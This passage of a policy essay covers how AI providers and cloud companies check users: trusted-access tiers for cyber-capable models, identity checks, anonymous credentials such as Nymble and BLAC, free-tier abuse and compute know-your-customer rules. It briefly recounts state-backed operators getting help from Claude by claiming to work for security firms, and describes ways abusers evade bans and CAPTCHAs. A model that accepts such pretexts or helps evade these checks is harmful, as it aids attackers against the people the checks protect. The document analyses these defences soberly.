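A provider could build a similar scheme for biology by asking for proof that a researcher works at a supervised laboratory and has approval for the project. The case for it is good, since Fable 5's filters kept many drug developers from using the model for much of their work. But a mistaken approval could do more lasting damage than in computing, because protecting people against a new virus takes much longer than patching software. So a biology scheme would need stricter checks on the project, and probably narrower categories, so that someone approved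 to work on snake venom does not also get help with viruses.

### Identity is not intent

A criminal with a genuine passport can pass an identity check. The check may still deter him, because once the provider has his name, the police can find him more easily and he will find it harder to evade a ban. Identity checks work best against people who fear prosecution, and do much less against a hacker whose own government employs or protects him.

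A professional record is better evidence. Operators from the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 simply told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Under the Red Team rules, they would have needed a registered company, certified testers and an example of past work. Most criminals would find that too much trouble, but a state could probably set up such a company within a year or two, or recruit someone who already works at one.

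People who apply for extra access are also more likely to be malicious than users in general, because an attacker has a strong reason to want it. If all 100 malicious users in the earlier worked example apply, along with 5,000 security professionals, about 2 per cent of applicants are malicious, compared with 0.01 per cent of all users. If each professional gains 20 times the value of an ordinary use, and each attacker does harm equal to 2,000 times that value, admitting all the professionals is worthwhile only if fewer than 50 attackers get in with them. If the extra access made each attacker ten times as harmful, the limit would be five.

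These numbers are invented, but they show why a check that is good enough for a modest increase in access may be far too weak for a large one. Users must therefore provide more evidence to reach the tiers where the model is more permissive.

Even a perfect check on the person doesn't show that a particular job is legitimate. A verified tester may exceed her contract without meaning harm, or may use her employer's access to attack a former colleague. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm when they apply that their tests are authorised, but this confirmation doesn't verify each target. OpenAI said in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission. A provider could ask a tester to prove control of a website before attacking it, for example by placing a code on it. This would be harder if the target were a factory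 network that isn't connected to the internet, or if the client wanted the test to stay secret.

Providers keep monitoring users after approving them. Anthropic requires data retention for the programme, except for some organisations already exempt from it for its most capable models, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. Misuse is easier to spot among approved users than among the public because the provider knows what work each organisation said it would do. If a hospital's security team starts probing a foreign bank's systems, the activity is suspicious even though each request would be normal for a penetration tester.

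### Stolen and shared access

A criminal who can't pass the checks may try to use the account of someone who has passed them. The risk grows with the level of access, since a stolen Red Team account may be almost as useful as a model without safeguards.

Hardware keys are a strong defence against fake login pages and stolen passwords. They don't stop an attacker who takes over a computer after its owner has logged in, or an employee who lends his access to a friend. OpenAI can remove an individual's approval if she turns off the required security settings, and she then has to verify her identity again.

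Hardware keys also don't protect API keys, such as the one the criminals linked to ShinyHunters used for about three weeks. Anthropic now requires Defense organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. This would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the criminals had also obtained the new key. The Defense tier will ban long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. Red Team and Specialized users already have to turn off API keys in Anthropic's developer console.

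The higher tiers also require background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. The caps of 75 and 25 users leave fewer accounts to steal and fewer employees to bribe. Anthropic advises organisations to treat access like any other special privilege and to give the higher tiers only to staff who need them for their work.

Approved companies could also pass access on to their customers. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only work on a company's own systems, and serving clients requires separate permission. Under a managed service, the company's staff use the model and the client receives only a finished report or repair. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, since selling these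 could undo much of the vetting.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. A small business can benefit from a powerful model through an approved firm without passing any checks itself, but it has to pay the firm and is limited to the services the firm chooses to offer.

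### Small, foreign and independent defenders

Defense access is the highest tier Anthropic gives individuals. A bug hunter, who earns money by finding and reporting flaws, can use it to confirm that a flaw is real. She can't get the Red Team tier however good her record is, because it is open only to organisations. This restriction reduces risk, since a lone user has no employer to supervise her or answer for her conduct, but it also excludes some skilled people whose work benefits everyone.

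Small organisations can apply but may struggle to meet the conditions. A bank has managed devices, background checks and a security certificate. A three-person testing firm may have none of these, and a village water company may not have a security team. Review delays also hurt small firms more, since a bank can work on something else while a tester may lose her only contract. Anthropic reduces this problem by giving applicants access to any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest of their application.

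Both companies have offered more than access. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that provides models, engineers and threat research to defenders of critical infrastructure, and acknowledged that many of them are severely short of resources. This help matters because a water company gains little from access if it has nobody to act on the results.

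Foreign defenders face restrictions unrelated to their conduct. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons it might reject an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates and the risk that it could be forced to hand over its access. The second concern is reasonable, since a government that can compel an organisation to share a tool can get the tool too. But an honest hospital may be refused because of laws it can't change, even though it still needs protection from criminals.

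Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, but government teams that test their own systems can apply for Red Team access. It is hard to decide which organisations belong in this group, because many security companies sell to both police and hospitals.

Some foreign organisations have had access from early on. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had joined Glasswing. In June, BT became the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). These are large institutions, so their access doesn't show that a small foreign company would be accepted as readily.

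Foreign members' access also depends on US government decisions. The government order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June covered Mythos 5 as well. A security team that relies on such a model needs a plan for suddenly losing access to it.

### Who decides

Access has become a competitive advantage in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to get Mythos Preview. A security vendor that is refused may lose customers to one that is approved. The AI companies that decide who gets access also sell it, so they have a commercial reason to favour large customers, even if they don't intend to.

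OpenAI has said it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In April, it promised to use clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate decisions over time.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined. Eight were banks or investment companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and nine were technology and security companies such as Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. All 17 are headquartered in the United States, and none is a hospital, water company, university or volunteer software project. OpenAI described them as firms "already world-renowned for enterprise security leadership", which is closer to a judgement of reputation than an objective test.

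The list is not a fair sample of the programme, because these were only the first organisations OpenAI named, large companies may be more willing to appear in an announcement, and thousands of individuals were due to join through the automated check. OpenAI also gave credits to smaller security firms, including Trail of Bits and Semgrep. OpenAI's promise is fairly convincing for the basic tier, where someone with an identity document, a paid plan and a security key has a clear way to get access. It is much less convincing for the most capable models, because organisations need separate approvals and OpenAI has more discretion over whom to admit.

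Applicants also can't easily check whether OpenAI follows its criteria. Its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some individuals' Blue access because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised, but asked them to reapply under the current rules and did not guarantee that they would regain access. Automated decisions avoid personal favouritism, but people who are wrongly refused still need someone with the power to correct the mistake.

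Anthropic publishes more detail about the evidence it accepts, and refused applicants can reapply after seven days. But it keeps wide discretion over an organisation's line of work, location and customers. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that the company also moved existing Glasswing members into the Specialized tier. These members didn't need a new approval for current models, whereas newcomers have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems. The organisations Anthropic picked in the spring therefore kept an advantage after it opened applications to others.

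Anthropic's help page doesn't list how many members the new programme has or how many applicants it has refused. Both companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many applicants they accept and reject, broken down by country, size and type of work. They could do this without naming anyone or telling attackers how the checks work.

Sharing the decision with the US government means Anthropic doesn't decide alone who gets the Specialized tier, and the government may know about threats that a company can't see. But the government isn't neutral, because it runs hacking operations of its own, and a foreign electricity company may not want to tell the US government which parts of the grid it plans to test. Shevlane's suggestion of a neutral third party would suit this tier better, though it would need access to secret intelligence and the trust of several governments.

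## Checking users without ending anonymity

Trusted access usually starts with an identity check, and in 2026 Anthropic began asking some ordinary users to verify their identity too. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users photograph their passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie with a phone. The document must be original, undamaged and in date. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, student cards, temporary paper documents or digital versions such as a driving licence stored on a phone.

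The pictures go to Persona, the company that also checked documents for OpenAI's trusted access trial. Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses them and how long it keeps them. Anthropic's staff can view the records in Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic doesn't store copies. It promises not to train models on the pictures, and shares them outside this arrangement only in response to valid legal demands. In an earlier version of these rules, Anthropic said that Persona had to delete the data within set time limits, but neither version gives those limits in days.

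Anthropic may ask for an identity check when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* added age and identity checks to the terms for its consumer plans from 8 July. According to a company spokesman cited in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the change affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. If Anthropic keeps to that, most users will never have to show a document, but its published rules would let it ask many more people for one.

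A successful check is fairly good evidence that someone with a genuine-looking document and a matching face was in front of the camera. It doesn't show what that person intends to do, or who will use the account later. Even the evidence about the face is getting weaker. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI tools can fake a selfie of anyone holding what looks like a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their passports. Requiring a live selfie makes bought photographs harder to use, but AI can also imitate a face on live video. American companies can pay to compare a licence with official records, but the service doesn't check the photograph.

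### What identity checks cost honest users

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees often struggle to get or keep one, and Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper documents, which probably makes its identity check harder for them to pass. A provider could accept more kinds of document, but forgers would then look for the easiest one to fake.

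Other people have identity documents but good reasons not to show them. A dissident or a journalist's source may be safe only while nobody can connect her name with her questions. Once a provider holds both, a government with the right legal powers can demand them. Adler and colleagues point to a Chinese proposal for a national system that would tie people's online activity to their legal identities. They fear that other institutions will turn to similar measures if AI-driven deception overwhelms them.

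Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attacker had compromised a customer service contractor and might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the pictures to review appeals about users' ages, so these people, like Anthropic's flagged users, had sent their documents to contest a decision. Persona stores the documents apart from the conversations, so a thief would have to break into both companies to learn who had asked what. But this also puts the documents of several companies' customers in one place.

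Identity checks may discourage legitimate research too, though direct evidence is scarce. The closest is Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US surveillance, even though reading them was legal. A toxicologist or a student of extremist propaganda might be even more cautious with an AI model, because the record contains their own questions, not just the titles of articles. But Penney studied a reaction to news about government surveillance, so his results can't show how many people an identity check would deter.

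Having no way to check users can also reduce access. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June applied only to foreign users, but the company had no immediate way to verify who they were, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

### Recognising a user without knowing her name

A provider can often apply its rules without knowing users' names. To keep a ban in place, it has to recognise a banned person who comes back. To limit free use, it has to count each person's use, and to enforce an age limit, it only has to know whether the person is old enough. Anonymous credentials, which cryptographers have been developing since the 1980s, let a user prove that she meets a condition without revealing who she is.

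Privacy Pass is one of the simplest schemes. Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues designed it in 2018 for people who had to solve repeated CAPTCHAs because they browsed through shared or anonymous network addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a version in 2024.

The user first passes a check, such as a single CAPTCHA. Her browser then picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, which signs it. When the browser removes the disguise, it has a valid signature on the original number, which the issuer has never seen. This works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The browser later gives the number and signature as a token to a website, which checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used the number before.

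A Privacy Pass token shows the website that the issuer approved the visitor, but neither the website nor the issuer can connect the token with the person who passed the check. The issuer can limit abuse by giving each user, say, 100 tokens a day. But if someone uses a token for a ransomware request, the website can't recognise that person's next token or tell the issuer whom to block. Privacy Pass is therefore useful against spam, which does harm through volume, but does little to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

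*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) added a way to block individual users. It was meant for websites such as Wikipedia, where vandals hid behind Tor, a network that conceals users' addresses by relaying their traffic through several computers. Administrators had responded by blocking all Tor users.

Nymble divides the job between two organisations. The user first connects directly to the Pseudonym Manager, which sees her network address and gives her a pseudonym for the day. She then connects through Tor to the Nymble Manager, shows it the pseudonym and names the website she wants to visit. It gives her a day's tickets for that site, for example 288 tickets that each cover five minutes. Neither manager learns both her address and the site, and the website sees only tickets that appear unrelated.

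If she defaces an article, the website sends her ticket to the Nymble Manager and gets back a key that lets it recognise her later tickets that day. Her visits before the complaint stay anonymous. She can check the website's blacklist before she connects, and leave if she is on it. The block lifts at the end of the day because, according to the Nymble project's *Nymble Overview*, an address may pass to somebody else and people should get another chance.

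Users have to trust the two managers. If the managers pool their records, they can work out who visits which site. Either could also get an innocent user blocked by giving her the pseudonym or tickets of someone already on the blacklist. In *BLAC*, Tsang, Au and colleagues (2008) therefore designed a system in which no third party can unmask anyone.

In BLAC, an organisation enrols each user and issues a credential tied to a secret number, *x*, that only the user knows. At each visit she leaves a ticket, which is essentially a random value *r* together with *t* = H(*r*)^*x*. H is a function chosen to make it impractical to calculate *x* from *t*. If she misbehaves, the website adds her ticket to its blacklist. Every visitor must then prove, without revealing their secret, that it did not produce any ticket on the list. She can't, so the website turns her away without learning who she is.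 A website can also choose to block people only after a set number of offences.

This privacy requires a lot of computing, because each visitor has to complete a proof for every ticket on the list. If the blacklist had 11.4 million entries, the number of bans Anthropic issued in the first half of 2026, a login would take over three hours even if each entry took only a millisecond. With Nymble, a server needs about a millisecond for the whole login.

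Both systems also hide the connection between one visit and the next. That is good for someone editing Wikipedia, but it takes away the account history that AI providers use to spot attacks split across visits.

### How a ban works with a personhood credential

Personhood credentials let each service keep such a history under a pseudonym. Adler and colleagues define them as digital credentials that let people show they are real people, not AIs, without disclosing any personal information. An issuer may give each person only one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and the issuer and the services can't link these pseudonyms even if they work together. The issuer could be a government, a company or a charity. It could prevent duplicates by checking identity documents or a body measurement such as an iris scan, or by asking existing members to vouch for new ones.

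Suppose a government office issues these credentials and an AI company accepts them.

1. Ruth shows her passport at the office. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the office adds the public key to its list of valid ones. It records that this passport has had its one credential, but not which key belongs to Ruth.
2. She signs up with the AI company. Her phone combines the secret key with the company's name to calculate a number, say 4817, known as a nullifier. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that 4817 comes from a secret matching some key on the office's list. The company has no record of 4817, so it opens an account.
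3. Over a week, Ruth gets help with several parts of a ransomware program. The company sees the pattern because all the requests came from one account. It closes the account and blocks 4817.
4. She returns with a new email address, a new network address and a false name. Her phone has to calculate the number again, and the same secret and company name always produce 4817. She can't make a valid proof for any other number, so the company refuses her.
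5. She goes back to the office for a second credential. The office finds her passport number in its records and turns her down.

The company has enforced the ban without learning Ruth's name. It also can't give her name to the police, so she has less to fear from prosecution than if she had shown her passport. If she signs up with a rival, her phone calculates a different number, so the two companies can't compare lists to discover that they have the same customer. This protects honest users, but it also helps offenders who divide their work between providers.

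Even with the credential, the company may learn her name if she pays by card. Her network address or the contents of her requests can also identify her.

| Scheme | Who issues it | What the service sees | How a ban works | Can the service follow one user over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | A government issues the document and a company checks it | Usually name and face | The provider looks for the same person in its records | Yes |
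| Privacy Pass | An organisation that relies on an earlier check | A valid token | No individual ban; the issuer limits the number of tokens | No |
| Nymble | Two separate managers | A ticket for each short period | The website recognises later tickets until the day ends | Only after a complaint |
| BLAC | An organisation that enrols users | A new ticket and a proof | The user can't prove that she is not on the blacklist | No |
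| Personhood credential | A government, company or charity | One pseudonym for that service | The service blocks the pseudonym | Yes, but only on that service |

### Lost phones, dishonest issuers and borrowed credentials

Ruth could try to escape her ban by claiming that she has lost her phone. The office doesn't know which key is hers, so it can't cancel the old one. If it gives her a new key, she also gets a new number and can return to the AI company. If it refuses, people who really lose their phones also lose their credentials.

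Adler and colleagues suggest credentials that expire quickly, so that people who lose one don't have to wait long for another. But if each renewal creates a new secret, renewing also ends any ban on the user. To make bans last longer, the issuer has to carry something over from the old credential to the new one, which usually means storing more information about its users.

Issuers could also abuse their position. Cryptography can stop them from tracing how people use their credentials, but not from creating credentials for people who don't exist. A government that runs influence campaigns could issue itself thousands, and one hostile to dissidents could refuse them credentials. Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. But a person could then get a credential from each. If Anthropic accepted three issuers and allowed one account per credential,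 the nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba would have required at least 1,667 people. Most criminals couldn't recruit that many, but Alibaba employs far more.

Criminals can also buy or steal credentials. Limiting each person to one credential reduces the supply and should raise the price, and sellers risk losing their own access if the buyer gets them banned. But someone who never planned to use an AI service has little to lose by selling her credential, particularly if she is poor. Issuers can make such sales less useful by regularly checking that the original holder still has the credential, since the buyer would then need the seller's help again. Frequent checks are a nuisance for everyone else, and may be hard to do without collecting more personal data.

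A scheme that reliably keeps offenders out will also keep out people banned by mistake. An innocent user whose appeal fails can often open another account now, but a personhood credential would prevent this, so providers would need a much better appeals process. They could also copy Nymble and let bans expire, perhaps after a month for a minor offence and several years for helping to build ransomware. Banning users only after repeated offences, as BLAC allows, would protect people who break a rule once by accident.

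A credential shows that a person enrolled, but she may have since handed her account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that agents could use credentials to prove they act for a real person. If an agent did harm and its owner failed to deal with it, a service could suspend her right to send agents there. This scheme would limit how many agents one person could run on the service, but a victim would still not know whom to sue. Per-person limits also fit poorly with an AI provider's own API, where many customers are companies and one developer may have good reason to run thousands of automated requests.

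### Where the schemes are in use

Of these schemes, Privacy Pass has come closest to everyday use. In 2022, Apple built a version called Private Access Tokens into its phones and computers, which lets people skip some CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver web pages for other sites, issue the tokens. Nymble's code was released, but neither Nymble nor BLAC appears to have gone into regular use on any large website.

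The largest system similar to personhood credentials is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises and announced in July 2024 that it had reached 6 million sign-ups. Several governments have investigated or restricted it over how it handles data, though some later lifted their restrictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company that developed World, and several of Adler's co-authors worked at OpenAI. Their paper discloses the connection, does not endorse World, and leaves open whether existing systems meet its two requirements. British Columbia's government issues a similar credential, and EU countries have until the end of 2026 to offer their residents digital identity wallets. Governments could build personhood credentials on such systems, but a digital identity card hides its holder's activity only if its designers require it to.

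Anthropic's published instructions for identity checks include no anonymous alternative. The company does not accept digital identity documents, so even a user whose government issues a privacy-protecting one has to photograph a physical card.

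## Customer checks and free tiers in cloud computing

Cloud companies usually know less than AI providers about what their customers are doing. An AI provider receives requests in words, while cloud customers choose their own programs and often encrypt their data. Some cloud companies have also given free computing to anyone with an email address, and criminals found ways to make money from it.

### Mining on free accounts

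GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers GitHub Actions, which can test a program automatically whenever someone changes it. The tests run on GitHub's computers, and in 2022 each free account got 2,000 minutes a month. The service can also run other code, including programs that mine cryptocurrency by doing huge numbers of calculations in return for digital coins.

At first, attackers used this computing through other people's projects. They copied a public project, added cryptocurrency mining code and sent the owners a pull request, a proposed change to their program. GitHub's computers ran the new code automatically, before any owner had read it. According to The Record's *GitHub investigating crypto mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure*, the attacks had been going on since at least November 2020, and one developer saw a single attack start up to 100 miners.

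Other attackers opened their own free accounts in bulk. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, describes a group she calls PurpleUrchin that had accounts on GitHub, the app-hosting service Heroku and several similar platforms. She estimates that the group would have needed several thousand free accounts to earn $137, and that a paying customer would have spent about $103,000 on the same computing, or about $750 for each dollar earned. PurpleUrchin could mine at this rate because the providers paid for the computing and the group's software did nearly all the work of opening accounts.

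Sign-up checks did little to stop the PurpleUrchin campaign, which stole computing resources from cloud platforms. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced more than 130,000 accounts to the group behind the campaign, including 100,723 on Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. GitHub's CAPTCHA asked users to pick out a picture of a spiral galaxy, and the group's software chose one by comparing a simple statistic about the red in each image. Requiring a payment card didn't fully prevent the abuse either. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid bills, one of them for $190, and concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards.

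### A narrow answer and a broad one

GitHub (2021) dealt with the pull requests by requiring someone with write access to a project to approve a first-time contributor's code before GitHub Actions will run it. The approval covers only the current version, so an attacker can't get harmless code approved and then swap in a miner. GitHub also began to penalise the account that sent the mining code instead of the project that received it, because penalising projects could block honest owners.

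This means a short wait for newcomers and a click for owners, but the clicks add up on large projects. In SciPy-Dev's *GitHub actions restrictions*, a discussion among developers of the scientific software SciPy, one participant called the step tiring for large projects and complained that GitHub was pushing the burden onto open-source maintainers. They said that Travis CI, a rival service, had dealt with the problem by kicking out open-source projects, so GitHub's version was probably milder.

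The approval step also doesn't stop an attacker from running a miner in his own project, where he doesn't need anybody's approval. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* reported over a thousand projects mining on GitHub Actions in 2022, a year after the change.

In August 2022, Heroku announced that its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of its free plans, and that it would start shutting down all the free plans on 28 November. The cheapest replacement cost $5 a month. At that price, PurpleUrchin's 100,723 accounts would cost about $500,000 a month, far more than mining could earn, so the scheme could continue only with stolen cards.

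But the fee applied to everyone. RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022) describes how students, teachers, hobbyists and charities had relied on the free plans. More than 20,000 people with diabetes, or parents of diabetic children, used Heroku to run Nightscout, a program for monitoring blood glucose remotely, and many of them relied on free plans too. Heroku helped Nightscout's users move to paid plans and promised credits to selected open-source projects. It also gave students $13 of credit a month for a year, and over 17,000 students had joined that program by the end of 2022. These credits were a kind of trusted access, but hobbyists outside the chosen groups had to pay or leave.

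Heroku's five-dollar fee is a small loss for most people, and it stopped a kind of abuse that, judging by the 100,000 fake accounts, the company could not control by other means. Heroku also charged the fee because it wanted to concentrate on paying customers and was bearing the cost of millions of unused accounts and apps.

GitHub has since tried a narrower measure against a different attack, in which criminals use stolen GitHub credentials to plant code that steals more credentials. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) began holding potentially malicious runs in public projects until someone with the right to change the project approves them while logged in through the website. This should stop a thief who has stolen only an access key for software. Owners now have to review a few suspicious runs, but the measure doesn't stop malicious runs that GitHub's detector misses.

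### Free AI computing

By 2026, people were also abusing free trials of AI services. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (Lin and Wang) reports that the payments company Stripe detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, and that much of the increase was at AI companies. In two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses and estimated that this saved them $4.4 million, or about $8 a trial.

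Stripe sells this service and claims it is 90 per cent accurate, but that figure doesn't show how many honest people the service turns away. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, said that roughly one in six new accounts on some AI platforms looked fraudulent, according to MEXC's *AI free-trial abuse is becoming a costly problem for startups, Stripe says* (2026). If a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, about 64 per cent of the people it flags are abusers. With one abuser in 10,000, as in the earlier worked example, that share would be under 0.1 per cent. Free-trial fraud is common enough for a fairly crude filter to be useful, and honest people who are wrongly blocked lose only a free trial.

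Stolen AI computing is also easier to turn into cash than stolen computing used to mine cryptocurrency. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* investigates a service called Poison Claude, which sold access to Anthropic's models. It did this through accounts it had collected that held free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud gave new customers. Poison Claude's customers paid 5 to 15 per cent of the official price, while PurpleUrchin's mining recovered about 0.13 per cent of the value of the computing it took. By this rough comparison, resale brings in 40 to 110 times as much for computing of the same value.

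Resale also hides who is using the model. The resale service Poison Claude had 881 users, took payment in cryptocurrency and sent their requests through its own pool of accounts. A second service claimed to rely on credits meant for startups. Okta, which sells login systems, recommends that AI companies require a passkey at sign-up and stop issuing access keys that never expire. Okta had not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracked, but few criminals have needed to get past them so far.

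A flat fee doesn't solve the problem if it buys unlimited usage. *From Volume to Value*, by Chutes, a company that runs AI models for customers, describes three or four businesses that sent their commercial traffic through $20-a-month subscriptions and used up to $6,400 worth of computing per account. Chutes began charging heavy users by usage and kept the cheap plan for everyone else. It was also changing a perk that had given early users 200 free requests a day, but Agar (2026), in *Community Announcement*, attributed that change to the growing hardware needs of new models.

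### Checking the largest customers

Free tiers attract abuse in small amounts from very many accounts, but training one of the most capable AI models takes so much computing that only a few customers can pay for it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify only those few customers.

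They would set the threshold by the total number of calculations a customer buys, starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out the total without looking at what the chips are doing. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second, the maximum is 10,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 10^15, or about 7.8 × 10^25 calculations. Chips never run at full speed for the whole period, and at 40 per cent the total would be about 3.1 × 10^25.

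A provider would get an alert when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off access at 100 per cent if the customer had not passed the checks. In practice, the provider would usually know about the customer's plans sooner, because customers negotiate with sales staff before renting thousands of linked chips.

The checks resemble those a bank makes. A company would give proof of incorporation, a list of its directors and the identity of its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it). It would also explain in general terms what it would use the computing for and whether it meant to rent any of it to others. The provider would compare the answers with official registers, keep a record of every large request it granted or refused, and watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

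The cloud provider would report any customer who matched a high-risk profile to the government. Egan and Heim suggest signs such as an appearance on the Entity List, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing than today's best models need. Some of these signs would flag innocent people. For example, one of the listed links is a director's current post at a research institution in a country of concern.

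Exempting small customers protects their privacy and avoids checks that are expensive relative to their bills. A $5,000 check adds 0.01 per cent to a $50 million bill, but even a simple check may cost more than a student's $5 of computing. Egan and Heim also argue that records on every AI project would give the government more information than it could use. They knew universal checks could be expensive, because American financial institutions had spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

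Banking also shows that such rules need enforcement. US banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but few complied until a regulator fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

### What a provider can infer without reading the data

Verifying a customer's identity doesn't establish how they use the chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined how much a provider could work out about this from information it mostly collects already. Their research included interviews with six commercial providers.

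| Information | What it helps to show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing a job can have used, and whether large-scale training was possible | Hardly |
| Data on the whole group of machines: electricity use, traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training or like answering users' requests | Yes, but the job will probably run more slowly |
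| Data on each machine: how busy its chips and memory are | The same, in more detail | Yes, at a similar cost |
| The customer's code and data | What the model is learning and what it is for | Providers normally don't look at it |

Large-scale training is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular patterns, and have little contact with the internet. A model serving the public has more internet traffic because it must receive requests and send replies.

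Classifiers can learn such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten model designs a job was using. That is encouraging, but researchers had produced most of the training examples in this field by running standard jobs on a few kinds of hardware, with no customer trying to fool them. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were unreported training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 other jobs.

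Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, using the classifier to check the declaration, and following up on doubtful cases. This level of scrutiny seems about right for a handful of customers with bills in the tens of millions. The method can't distinguish a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons if both train in the same way. Customers may one day be able to prove such details through confidential computing, in which the hardware verifies a program without revealing it, but the technology needs more development.

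The amount of computing a customer uses is also an imperfect guide to how powerful its models are. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as its final training run, so a customer above the threshold may have trained several modest models and no powerful one.

### The rule proposed in the United States

The US government began working on customer checks for cloud computing before the AI boom. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks in the SolarWinds attack, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September, but the work stalled when the industry objected.

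The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024, would require American cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and network addresses, and to identify the owners of any corporate customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have the same duties. Providers would have a year to comply once the rule was final, according to Mondaq (2024).

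Providers would also have to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would cover the expected computing power, the start and finish dates, and the customer's security practices. The government could then order the provider to close an account or refuse to open one.

The identity checks were much broader than those Egan and Heim wanted, because they had no size threshold. They would have covered even a foreigner renting one small server. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance* also lists proxies and domain name services among the products affected. That breadth fits the original purpose, since hackers need ordinary servers, not giant clusters. But it would burden many harmless customers, and a provider would first need a way to establish which customers were foreign.

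*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) sets out the main objections to the US know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. These companies can't easily verify how a customer trains or tests a model, so they would have to rely on what the customer told them. The rule rested on a 1970s emergency-powers law that some legal scholars thought presidents were already overusing. Allies disliked that Washington could cut off their companies without explaining why, and a group of French experts warned President Macron that the rule's reporting requirements could expose trade secrets and strengthen American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information. This would address much of the allies' complaint, but it would take years to negotiate.

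A final version of the Department of Commerce's proposed rule on customer checks for cloud providers was expected before the end of 2024, but none seems to have followed. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

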